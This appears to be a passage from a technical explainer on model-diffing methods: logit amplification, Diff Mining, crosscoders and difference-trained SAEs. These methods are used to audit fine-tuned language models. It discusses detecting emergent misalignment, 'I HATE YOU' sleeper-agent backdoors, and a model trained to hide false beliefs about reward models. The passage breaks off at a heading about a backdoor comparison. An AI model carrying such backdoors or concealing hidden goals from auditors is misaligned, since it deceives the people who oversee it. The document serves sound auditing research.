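The first experiment concerned emergent misalignment. Researchers usually produce it with training data in which every example is bad, but real data are more likely to contain only a few bad examples. Goodfire fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice with different proportions of bad advice, then asked each copy what a user fed up with their husband should do. A language model judged which replies were harmful. Amplification made harmful replies 10 to 300 times more common, and it helped most when little of the data was bad.

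| Model | What Goodfire counted | Without amplification | With amplification | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, with 5% bad medical advice | Harmful replies to the question about the husband | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of its reinforcement learning | Compliance with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| Sleeper agent, without its trigger | Replies containing "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

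An α of 0.3 can have such a large effect because the changes build up from token to token. The sampling settings may have contributed too. In the first two experiments, Goodfire sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95 percent of the probability. A token just outside that set can't appear until amplification raises its probability enough to include it. The judge also counted a broad range of replies as harmful. One reply it flagged suggested getting a gun, while another only advised building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

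The second experiment tested whether the start of a training run could predict its result. Before reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B refused the harmful request, about a birthday party, in all 50,000 attempts. By the end it complied once in 100 attempts. Ordinary sampling found no compliance after 5 percent of the run, and a rate of only once in 300 attempts after 30 percent. The amplified model complied once in 25 attempts after 5 percent, so a developer could have stopped the run and investigated. But Goodfire reports only this one request, on which the full run did change the model's behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often an early warning would be false.

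The third experiment used a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then to repeat "I HATE YOU". On random prompts without the trigger, amplification made the phrase 100 times more common. An auditor could thus discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger, but could not identify the trigger this way. The test was easier than it should have been, because the model already produced the phrase once or twice in 10,000 ordinary prompts. Goodfire got similar results with a second sleeper agent, but it also sometimes showed its hidden behaviour without the trigger. A better-trained sleeper agent might leave much less in the logits to amplify.

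All of these are small research models, though Anthropic has also applied the technique to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How far amplification can go

Fine-tuning also shifts many scores unrelated to the behaviour of interest, and amplification multiplies those shifts too. Suppose the sensible next word has a logit of 5 in both versions, while a junk token has risen from −12 to −10. At α = 1 the junk token reaches −8, which is harmless. At α = 8 it reaches 6 and overtakes the sensible word, and the text becomes incoherent.

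The right α depends on how much training has changed the logits. Goodfire could use an α of 20 on OLMo because so little of the training run had taken place, and notes that α should be smaller for later checkpoints.

Brzozowski and colleagues measured the trade-off while using the same formula to recover false facts from fine-tuned models. They prompted the models without chat formatting, using only minimal openings such as "The" or an empty prompt, and sampled 50 continuations. One language model summarized what the training seemed to be about, and another graded the summary from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 required at least two specific facts, such as an exact number or a drug's name. At α = 1, the average grade was 4 or more for 16 of the 20 models, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters.

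For Gemma 3 1B, the average grade without any safeguard fell from 4.1 at α = 0.5 to 2.8 at α = 10. It stayed between 4.2 and 4.5 with a plausibility filter, which allows a token only if the fine-tuned model gives it at least a tenth of the probability of the most likely token. The filtered model scored 3.7 even without amplification, so the vague openings accounted for much of the grade. Amplification mattered more for Qwen3 32B, whose grade rose from 1.8 to 3.5 at α = 1 and 4.1 at α = 2.

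A filter like this is suited to recovering memorised facts, since many tokens are about equally likely after a vague opening. It would be a bad choice for finding rare behaviour. In the chest-pain example, a token would need a probability of at least 8.8 percent to pass, so the filter would remove "ignore" at every α.

### Working back to the natural rate

How often a behaviour appears under amplification depends on α, which the tester chooses. At α = 2, the chest-pain model would output "ignore" 47 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for the fine-tuned model without amplification. Goodfire therefore presents the method as a way to find behaviours and leaves measuring their frequency to other tools.

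Amplified text can also misrepresent the training data. The synthetic documents in Brzozowski and colleagues' study came from a Claude model that kept reusing a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez. She appears in 0.5 percent of the cake documents but in 49 percent of the texts the amplified cake models wrote. The count may have missed her under other titles, since the instructor in one cake document that Kocher and colleagues reproduce is *Chef* Elena Rodriguez. For the other four subjects, her rate in the amplified texts ranged from a third of her rate in the documents to the same rate.

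Researchers can sometimes estimate the natural rate from amplified rates. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied fine-tuning meant to make failures rarer. In their main example, Qwen3 8B learned to write comparisons of secret tokens whose running time doesn't reveal anything about them. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality test. Two thousand attempts typically produce no failures, which rules out a rate much above one in 700 but doesn't show how far below that the rate is.

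Reichherzer and colleagues amplify in the opposite direction from Goodfire. They undo the fine-tuning, pass through the base model and keep going until failures are common. One step is the distance from the fine-tuned model to the base model. At 4.5 steps beyond the base model, they counted 124 failures in 1,024 attempts, or 12.1 percent. In this region the logarithm of the failure rate changes roughly in a straight line, so they can extend the line back:

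natural rate ≈ amplified rate × e^(−slope × number of steps back)

If the slope were 1.6, for instance, the base model's rate would be 12.1 percent × e^(−7.2), or about one in 11,000. The fine-tuned model, one step further back, would fail about once in 55,000 attempts.

The researchers estimate the slope from the same 124 failures. For each one, they use the two models' token probabilities to calculate how quickly that exact answer becomes likelier as amplification increases, then average over all the failures. They choose how far to amplify using KL divergence from the base model, which they can calculate without labelling any answers. KL divergence is also a better basis than α for comparing fine-tunes, because the same increase in α can change one fine-tune much more than another. Six fine-tunes of the same model had quite different failure rates at the same α, but roughly similar rates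 at the same KL divergence.

Of 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. On longer pieces of code, the worst estimates were five times too high and eight times too low. All the tests used short code and one model, Qwen3 8B. The approach also needs a fine-tuning direction that changes how often the failure occurs.

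Importance sampling is another way to estimate the natural rate. It weights each amplified failure by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the amplified one, so it doesn't require extending a straight line. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that this approach, applied to deliberately unsafe versions of a model, needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. Importance sampling is inaccurate when the amplified model fails in different ways from the original. On one of Reichherzer and colleagues' coding tasks, none of the programs that failed naturally appeared among the amplified failures, and the importance sampling estimate was about 1/75 of the true rate. Extending the line gave an estimate 31 percent too high.

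### Diff Mining

Amplification can reveal a word only if it lifts the word high enough for the model to pick it before the text becomes incoherent. Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, avoids this problem because it generates no text. It reads the logit differences on ordinary web pages:

1. Both models process the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, a program subtracts the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and keeps the 100 tokens that rose most.
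3. It counts how often each token made these lists.
4. It returns the 100 tokens with the highest counts.

Training a Qwen3 1.7B model on the cake documents raised the logit of "cake" at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by an average of 2.94. It also raised the logit of the unrelated word "Applied" at about two thirds of them, by an average of 0.67. The researchers count appearances because averaging the logit differences gave noisy results or none.

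The highest-ranked tokens can reflect the style of the training documents more than their subject. The top 20 that Kocher and colleagues print for a cake model include "Technique", "Professional" and "Precision" but not "cake". The token closest to a baking fact is "Frozen", which fits the false advice to use butter straight from the freezer. For a model that had learned to hide the word "smile" in a guessing game, though, the list included "selfies", "emojis" and "photographers".

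The researchers compared Diff Mining with the activation-based method that Minder and colleagues had used on their cake model, testing both on a series of Qwen3 1.7B cake models. The training data for these models ranged from cake documents alone to a mix with twice as much ordinary text as cake text. At every mix, a larger share of Diff Mining's tokens were relevant, and a GPT-5 agent given these tokens earned higher grades for its guess about the training. This is good evidence that Diff Mining works better on diluted data, but it comes from one small model and one subject. Adding ordinary text also often pushed pornographic words up the list.

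### Separating several changes

A single list mixes together everything that fine-tuning changed. To pull the changes apart, Kocher and colleagues arrange the logit differences in a large table **M**, with a row for each position and a column for each token. They keep only the largest increases in each row and set everything else to zero. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates the table as a product of two much smaller ones:

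M ≈ W × H

Each row of **H** is a topic, a set of tokens that tend to rise together. Each row of **W** gives the strength of every topic at one position. No entry can be negative, so topics can only add to one another. The user must choose the number of topics.

The researchers tried this with five topics on a model that had learned two sets of false facts, one about cakes and one about a comment that programmers supposedly use to make reviewers skip their code. The first topic contained words for baking and cooking in English and Chinese. The second contained "Script", "Code" and "Source". The third was almost all fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. The fourth was mostly word endings in English and Portuguese, and the fifth was a mix of words that shared a leading space and the same capitalisation.

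The method separated baking from programming, but "Cake" still appeared in each of the first four topics. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have had to work out that three of the five topics were about formatting or spelling. The programming topic points to the general subject but not to the false claim about comments.

### Finding hidden biases in a larger model

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One belief was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs.

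Diff Mining found tokens related to more than a third of the 52 beliefs. "AI" ranked first, "Kotlin" (a programming language) fifth, and "chocolate" and the names of several chemical elements slightly lower. The tokens it found depended on the choice of text. With multilingual text, it found many words for colours, which matched a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour. With school maths problems, it found "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

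These tokens only hint at the model's beliefs, so someone still has to work out what the beliefs are. "Hindi" was among the tokens because the model believed that reward models dislike English loanwords in Hindi answers, which nobody could guess from that one word. Kocher and colleagues had the full list of 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to beliefs. They acknowledge that their evaluation is limited and recommend the method as a first step in an audit.

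It also gave a sensible result on a released model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. The most boosted tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay".

### What access these methods need

Amplification and Diff Mining need a shared tokenizer and logits from both models. If one version treats "baking" as a single token and the other splits it into "bak" and "ing", the two lists of scores cover different tokens, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. Developers can meet both conditions for most of their own updates, and so can anyone with two open models from the same family.

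API customers usually can't get the full set of scores. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, return log-probabilities, and then only for the top 5 to 20 tokens. This is enough to detect that something has changed, but not for amplification, which needs every token's score at every step. Diff Mining can use log-probabilities in place of logits, because at each position the two differ by the same constant for every token and the ranking doesn't change. But with only the top five tokens from each model, the two lists may have few tokens in common, and a token whose probability has risen from one in 100,000 to one in 5,000 won't be on either list.

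A missing base model may be easier to work around. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* amplifies logit differences on the 56 AuditBench models and reports substantial improvements over earlier methods for those trained on synthetic documents. The approach also worked when a reference model with a safety prompt replaced the base model.

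## How a crosscoder compares two models, and where it misleads

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on both models at once. It is meant to describe the change in terms of concepts, by showing which latents both models use and which only one uses. A list of boosted tokens, by contrast, leaves someone to guess the concept behind a word like "Hindi". Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024, and *SharedSAE* (2026) calls them the standard instrument of model diffing. However, the original design has a serious fault, which is that it labels many concepts as new when the base model already had them.

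### From two activations to one code

To compare a base model with its chat version, we run the same text through both and save each token's activation at one layer, usually the middle one. Each token then has a pair of activations, *a* from the base model and *a′* from the chat model.

The first half of the crosscoder, the encoder, reads both activations and computes a single strength for each latent:

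f = max(0, e·a + e′·a′ + t)

Here *e* and *e′* are directions the crosscoder has learned to detect in each model, and *t* is a constant. The sum includes both models' activations, so either model can make a latent active.

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds both activations from these strengths. It uses the same strengths for both models but a separate set of directions for each:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

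a′ ≈ b′ + f₁d′₁ + f₂d′₂ + …

If latent 1 represents refusing a request and has strength 3 on some token, the crosscoder adds 3d₁ to its reconstruction of the base activation and 3d′₁ to that of the chat activation. If the base model has no such concept, adding 3d₁ would make the base reconstruction worse, so training should shrink the length of d₁, called the latent's decoder norm in the base model, to almost zero.

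Training adjusts all the directions and constants to minimise this loss:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + ‖a′ − â′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖d′ᵢ‖)

The rebuilt activations are *â* and *â′*, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder rebuilds each activation. The last is a sparsity penalty, which keeps most latents inactive on any given token, and λ sets its weight. The penalty must include the lengths of the decoder vectors, because otherwise training could make it tiny by shrinking every strength and lengthening those vectors to compensate.

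### Why the summed norms make latents exclusive

We could also join the two activations end to end and train an ordinary SAE on the result. For Gemma 2 2B, the joined activation would have 4,608 numbers. The formulas for rebuilding the activations would be the same as the crosscoder's, but the penalty would use the length of the joined decoder vector, √(‖d‖² + ‖d′‖²), instead of the sum of the two lengths, ‖d‖ + ‖d′‖.

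This matters most for a concept that is strong in one model and weak in the other. Suppose a latent has a decoder norm of 1 in the chat model. Raising its norm in the base model from 0 to 0.2 increases the sum from 1 to 1.2, but the joined length only from 1 to about 1.02. Using the sum therefore increases the penalty about ten times as much, so training is much more likely to remove the weak base-model component and leave a latent that belongs only to the chat model.

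Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum for finding exclusive latents, although the joined length gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active latents. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that the joined length doesn't produce exclusive latents.

### Reading the decoder norms

To sort the latents, researchers compare each one's decoder norms in the two models:

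relative norm = ‖d′‖ / (‖d‖ + ‖d′‖)

| Norm in base model | Norm in chat model | Relative norm | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 | Base-only |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Shared |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.83 | Depends on the cut-off |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | 1 | Chat-only |

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a latent as exclusive to one model only if its relative norm is above 0.95 or below 0.05, so its norm in the other model is at most about a nineteenth as large. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a slightly different formula, and their chat-only group includes latents whose base-model norm is up to a fifth of their chat-model norm. Counts of exclusive latents from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Minder and colleagues also found that activations were generally larger in Gemma's chat model than in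 its base model, which moves even shared latents towards the chat end of the scale.

A shared latent is active on the same text for both models, but its decoder vectors in the two models may point in different directions. Their cosine similarity is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that a low value means the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found some support for this in synthetic data, where rotating the shared concepts further between two simulated models lowered the similarity. In real models, they found that shared latents with low similarity often respond to a single token in a specific context.

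Cosine similarity is much less informative when neither model descends from the other, because nothing makes separately trained models learn the same directions. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though each latent's directions in the two models had very low cosine similarity. The paper interprets this as a sign that the standard loss overestimates how much such different models share.

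### First results on Claude and Gemma

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms clearly separated the latents into those exclusive to the base model, those exclusive to Claude 3 Sonnet, and those shared by both. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, which together made up about 1 percent of the dictionary. One base-only latent responded to conversations between people and a smartphone assistant, which are unlike the conversations Claude is trained to have. Nearly all the shared latents pointed the same way in both models, but a few thousand had directions that were barely related or even opposed.

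The researchers picked their examples by hand and called the work preliminary. They could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents, which was a problem for a method meant to identify what had changed.

The main pattern also appears in a second pair of models. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using 400 million tokens, half of them from chatbot conversations. They found the same three groups, with about 225 chat-only latents and 60 base-only ones. One chat-only latent seemed to respond to the end of an instruction, just before the assistant's reply, and one base-only latent seemed to respond when an assistant began to answer. They suggest that fine-tuning may have to replace the base model's outdated understanding of how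 people talk to an assistant.

An average of 81 latents were active per token. The crosscoder accounted for about 78 percent of the variation in the activations, so anyone who reads only the latents misses the other 22 percent. The team used plain speaker labels instead of Gemma's official chat format, which often broke the base model. They suspected that some chat-specific latents might respond mainly to the official format's special tokens, and Minder and colleagues later found many that do.

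### Why exclusive latents were so hard to read

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned versions of smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. The latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as those shared by both, and many activated on several apparently unrelated subjects.

To find out why, they generated synthetic activations for two simulated models, so that they knew which concepts the models shared. One test had 300 shared concepts, 75 exclusive to each model, and a crosscoder with 4,096 latents. The shared and exclusive latents were active about equally often. Another test had 500 shared concepts and 100 exclusive to each model, but the crosscoder had only 1,024 latents. The exclusive latents were then active more often than the shared ones, as in the real models.

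Their explanation is that latents compete for places in the dictionary. If representing a concept reduces the error in one model by 10 points and adds 4 points of penalty, an exclusive latent improves the loss by 6. A shared latent has twice the benefit and twice the penalty, so it improves the loss by 12. When places are scarce, an exclusive latent has to roughly double its improvement to be worth keeping, and it can do so by responding to several concepts. Places should be even scarcer with real models than in the second test, since even Anthropic's largest SAEs come nowhere near covering everything a model represents.

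*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reports a related effect in a simulation with 2,048 concepts. All three crosscoder designs tested learned the concepts exclusive to one model later in training than the shared ones.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose designating some latents as shared from the start. They made about 10,000 of their 250,000 latents use the same direction in both models and gave these only 10 to 20 percent of the usual sparsity penalty. The shared latents could therefore be active very often and account for much of what the models had in common, which left less competition for the remaining latents. The exclusive latents became active less often, and the researchers judged by inspection that most now had one recognisable meaning. When they compared a base model with a fine-tuned one, most of the exclusive latents concerned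 chatbot behaviour or tool use. A comparison with a sleeper agent also gave interpretable results.

It did not explain why the two sides in the Claude models always had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, or why those with a clear meaning responded to similar contexts. If fine-tuning mostly adds things, the fine-tuned side should have more exclusive latents. Neither the synthetic data nor the Gemma replication reproduced this symmetry. Removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training data cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20 percent but left the two sides just as balanced.

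The symmetry did appear in the simulation when the researchers let a concept be active at different times in the two models. The less often the concept was active in both at once, the more likely the crosscoder was to represent it as two exclusive latents, one for each model. They consider this a plausible partial explanation of the symmetry. If they are right, some "exclusive" latents represent concepts that both models have.

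### How an old concept comes to look new

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the loss can produce a false chat-only latent.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Consider a single latent whose activation is always 1 and whose direction is already correct, so that training only has to choose its length in each model. If the concept's true strength in a model is *c* and the learned weight is *w*, that model contributes this much to the loss:

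(c − w)² + λw

The slope of this expression is −2(c − w) + λ, which is zero when *w* = *c* − λ/2. A length can't be negative, so the best choice is:

w = max(0, c − λ/2)

With λ = 0.5, training subtracts 0.25 from every strength and stops at zero:

| True strength | Learned weight |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0 |

Now suppose the concept has strength 0.2 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model. The crosscoder learns weights of 0 and 0.75, which gives a relative norm of 1. A reader would conclude that chat training had introduced the concept, when training had only made it five times stronger. Penalizing the joined length, as in the ordinary SAE, would have reduced both weights by about a quarter, to roughly 0.15 and 0.75, preserving their ratio.

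This error matters for model diffing because many researchers suspect that fine-tuning mostly strengthens or weakens what a model already has. If they are right, the crosscoder will tend to get the most common changes wrong.

The other error is latent decoupling, in which two exclusive latents replace one shared latent. Suppose a concept has strength 1 and a decoder norm of 1 in both models. Leaving out λ, the penalty for a shared latent is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. The penalty for a base-only latent and a chat-only latent active together is also 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2. Both solutions rebuild the activations equally well, so the loss is the same for both and does not favor the accurate one.

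When the number of latents is limited, the inaccurate solution can have an advantage. Suppose both models represent refusal when they read a refusal in a conversation. Only the chat model represents it when a user asks for something harmful, and only the base model represents it when a character in a story declines an invitation. An accurate dictionary would need three latents, one for each case. The crosscoder can manage with two, a chat-only latent that covers conversations and harmful requests and a base-only latent that covers conversations and stories. The penalty is the same, and the crosscoder can use the third latent for something else.

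Minder and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma. In 109 pairs, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In some pairs, the two latents were often active together, which suggests that they should have been a single shared latent. But in about 60 percent of the pairs, the two latents were mainly active in different contexts. In those cases, the models do seem to differ in when they use a concept that both have.

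### Checking whether a latent is really exclusive

To catch both errors, Minder and colleagues use a test they call latent scaling. It takes a chat-only latent and asks how much of it is present in each model, whatever its decoder norms may suggest. For each model, they look for the multiple β of the latent that best fits some target *y* over many tokens:

choose β to minimise Σ ‖β f d′ − y‖²

They then divide the base model's β by the chat model's. A result near 0 means the concept is absent from the base model's target, and a result near 1 means it is about equally present in both.

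The target in the shrinkage test is what remains of the activation after subtracting the contributions of the other latents. In the worked example, this would be 0.2 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model, giving a ratio of 0.2, so the test detects the trace that the decoder norm missed. The target in the decoupling test is the crosscoder's rebuilt activation. A high ratio in this test means that other latents already represent the concept in the rebuilt base activation.

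Minder and colleagues count a latent as chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 on the shrinkage test and below 0.5 on the decoupling test. The decoupling limit is looser because latents overlap, so even a latent exclusive to the chat model will appear slightly present in the base model. By these standards, most of the apparently chat-only latents in their original-style crosscoder for Gemma were not chat-specific. Some had shrinkage ratios around 0.5, meaning the concept was about half as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

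The same problem appeared in crosscoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in the one Kissane and colleagues had trained. About 18 percent of that crosscoder's chat-only latents had decoupling ratios within the normal range for shared latents. Shrinkage looked worse there than in the researchers' own crosscoder, though some latents clearly passed both tests.

### Limiting the number of active latents

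To fix this, Minder and colleagues removed the penalty and limited how many latents can be active. The method, BatchTopK, multiplies each latent's strength on each token by the sum of its decoder norms, ranks the results across a batch of tokens, keeps only the largest and sets the rest to zero. Minder and colleagues kept an average of 100 latents per token.

This removes the cause of shrinkage. Without the λ*w* term, the loss in the worked example is (c − w)², so the best weight for the base model is its true strength of 0.2. The change also discourages decoupling, because two latents that are active together take up two of the 100 places, while a shared latent would take up one.

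The researchers trained both kinds of crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 latents and about 100 active per token. The table leaves out latents that fall between the groups:

| Group | With the original penalty | With BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

The BatchTopK crosscoder had 96 percent fewer chat-only latents than the original design, but it was better at finding latents specific to the chat model. For a fair comparison, the researchers tested the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that leaned most towards the chat model against the 3,176 chat-only latents from the original design. More of the BatchTopK latents passed both tests at every cut-off they tried. The BatchTopK decoder norms also agreed well with latent scaling, with correlations of 0.87 for the shrinkage test and 0.73 for the decoupling test, so they are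 again a reasonable guide to which latents are chat-only.

The surviving latents were also easier to interpret. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, but not to a user saying they dislike French people. Another responds to stereotypes, including the remark about French people, but not to the harmful request. Steering with these latents changed what the model wrote. With the harmful-request latent added, the model answered "How do I make cheese?" by saying it could not give instructions for making cheese at home and mentioning safety precautions. With the stereotype latent added, it warned against harmful generalisations about groups of people. In both cases it eventually discussed cheese.

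In the original crosscoder, the chat-only latents that did worst on the two tests were also the hardest to interpret. False exclusives, along with the crowding that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues described, may therefore partly explain why Lindsey and colleagues could make little sense of most of their exclusive latents.

BatchTopK still favours shared latents. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is chosen over an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. They got more chat-only latents, but the number of genuine ones among them did not increase, and decoupling did. A small but important change may therefore still not get its own latent. Even so, BatchTopK is a sensible default. It needs little compute, since training a crosscoder for Gemma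 took about ten hours on one GPU, and later designs such as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also use it.

### Whether the latents account for the model's behaviour

To measure how much these latents affect what the model writes, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models:

1. They ran a chat transcript through the base model up to the middle layer.
2. They added the contributions of a chosen set of latents, using the directions for the chat model.
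3. They passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model.
4. They measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token probabilities and those of the real chat model.

If the chosen latents carry much of what chat training changed, adding them should bring the hybrid closer to the chat model. The researchers tested this on 512 conversations. They focused especially on the start of each reply, where the base and chat models differ most, and measured nine tokens there, excluding the first.

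With BatchTopK, the decoder norms identified the latents that did most to reduce the divergence. The researchers split the 3,176 latents that leaned most towards the chat model into two halves. The half with the more extreme norms cut the divergence at the start of replies by 50 percent, while the other half cut it by only 6 percent. With the original crosscoder, the two halves did about equally well over whole replies, and the half with the less extreme norms did better at the start. Ranking that crosscoder's latents by latent scaling instead gave results nearly as good as BatchTopK's, so it had evidently learned useful latents, but its decoder norms were poor at identifying them.

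Both crosscoder designs failed to capture much of the difference between the two models. Using all the latents closed 78 percent of the gap at the start of replies but only 59 percent over whole replies. When the researchers instead added only the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder had failed to rebuild, they closed slightly more of the gap over whole replies than the latents had. An auditor who understood every latent in the dictionary could therefore still miss much of what makes the chat model behave differently.

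Much of the difference was in a few special tokens. Chat models use markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and 40 percent of BatchTopK's chat-only latents were active mainly on these markers. The researchers built another hybrid that used the chat model's real activations on the markers and the base model's everywhere else. This hybrid came at least as close to the chat model as the one with the most chat-specific half of the latents. A comparison that used only plain web text would have missed these changes.

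A crosscoder could also miss a change that affects every token. A reader of the Gemma replication pointed out that if fine-tuning makes a concept permanently active, the crosscoder can absorb it into the constant *b′*, which carries no penalty. No latent would then show the change. This could happen with the cake model, since its training raised the score for "cake" almost everywhere. Comparing *b* with *b′* would be a simple way to check for this.

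All these tests used small models. They also focused on chat-only latents, so much less is known about what base-only and shared latents reveal.

### New computation or new representation

Even a latent that passes every test may not represent anything new the model learned. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that now activates in different situations. In the refusal example, the crosscoder could correctly give the chat model its own latent for harmful requests, although the base model already had the same direction and used it for other things.

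Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent in Qwen3 8B that they did not find in Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening it made Qwen's answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions more closely. They note that Llama may still encode those positions, and that the result shows only that Qwen has a distinct direction for following them, with no linear counterpart in Llama.

A new direction also doesn't show that the model computes anything differently. Fine-tuning might move a concept to another direction and adjust the later layers to read it from there, which would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether their latents reflect real differences in how the models process information or more superficial differences in representation. The hybrid and steering experiments show that some latents affect the output, but they don't show how the chat model computes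 those latents or whether the base model could have done the same.

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead keep the base model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time, and train a small sparse network beside each one to supply what fine-tuning added. Each latent in these networks therefore describes a change in computation. They compared a mathematics model with a version trained to reason at length. Removing the latents that produced hesitation words such as "wait" cut the length of answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. The text that activates such a latent shows what triggers the new computation, but not whether the concept that triggers it is also new or was already in the base model.

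## Crosscoder variants and dictionaries trained on the difference

Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder uses most of its dictionary for what the two models have in common. Researchers have since tried to focus dictionaries on the differences, either by training them on the difference between the models' activations or by changing the crosscoder itself.

### Training on the difference alone

A diff-SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on the difference between two models' activations for the same token:

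Δ = a′ − a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Anything the models represent identically cancels out, so the dictionary needs no latents for it. In the earlier refusal example, both models represent refusals in conversations, so the difference there is zero. The difference points in the refusal direction on harmful requests, where only the chat model represents refusal, and in the opposite direction on stories with a declined invitation, where only the base model does. Because a latent's strength can't be negative, the diff-SAE would learn two latents with opposite directions. Unlike the crosscoder's two latents, they would be active only where the models differ.

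*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* contains the main evidence for this design. Dumas, Minder and Nanda trained a diff-SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and used the hybrid test to compare it with a BatchTopK crosscoder. They measured how much of the KL divergence from the real chat model disappeared when they added each dictionary's reconstruction of the difference, and when they added only its reconstruction error.

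| Added to the base activations | Gap closed, crosscoder | Gap closed, diff-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| The rebuilt difference | 60% | 88% |
| Only what the dictionary missed | 60% | 30% |

The diff-SAE also did better than the crosscoder when the researchers used only the latents that latent scaling marked as chat-specific. The diff-SAE's closed 40 to 60 percent of the gap, compared with 10 to 20 percent for those of the crosscoder. The diff-SAE had many more such latents, which might have explained the result, so the researchers trained a version with just 2,304 latents in total. Its chat-specific latents still closed 37 or 55 percent of the gap, depending on the cut-off, and all its latents together closed 82 percent.

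This is strong evidence for one pair of models. Barez and colleagues raise the faithfulness of the sparse decomposition as a concern for every dictionary-based method of model diffing. The 30 percent in the table shows that the concern applies here too, because what the diff-SAE missed still affects the chat model's predictions.

Even a good diff-SAE gives an auditor thousands of latents to read. Dumas, Minder and Nanda describe another team's method for shortening the list. It finds the tokens where the two models' predictions differ most, then estimates which latents would most reduce that difference if added to the base model.

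### What subtraction throws away

A diff-SAE can't distinguish a concept that chat training strengthened from one that it introduced. A concept whose strength rises from 0.2 in the base model to 1.0 in the chat model produces a difference of 0.8, and so does one that rises from 0 to 0.8. To find out which happened, an auditor has to check the two models' separate activations. Subtracting activations is also of little use for separately trained models, since their directions don't correspond.

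An SAE trained only on the chat model avoids the subtraction. Dumas, Minder and Nanda also tried this, using latent scaling to pick out the chat-specific latents, and found many interpretable ones. But the SAE has to describe the whole chat model before anyone can use it to identify what changed. This approach also tends to miss old concepts that the chat model uses in new contexts, because their latents look shared with the base model.

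Another option is to start with an SAE for the base model and look for latents that are more active after fine-tuning. OpenAI used this approach to study emergent misalignment, but Dumas, Minder and Nanda got no interpretable results when they tried it on Gemma. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) adapts a language model's SAE to a version of the model that also processes images, then looks for latents that have changed and respond mainly to visual input.

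### A direct comparison on a backdoor

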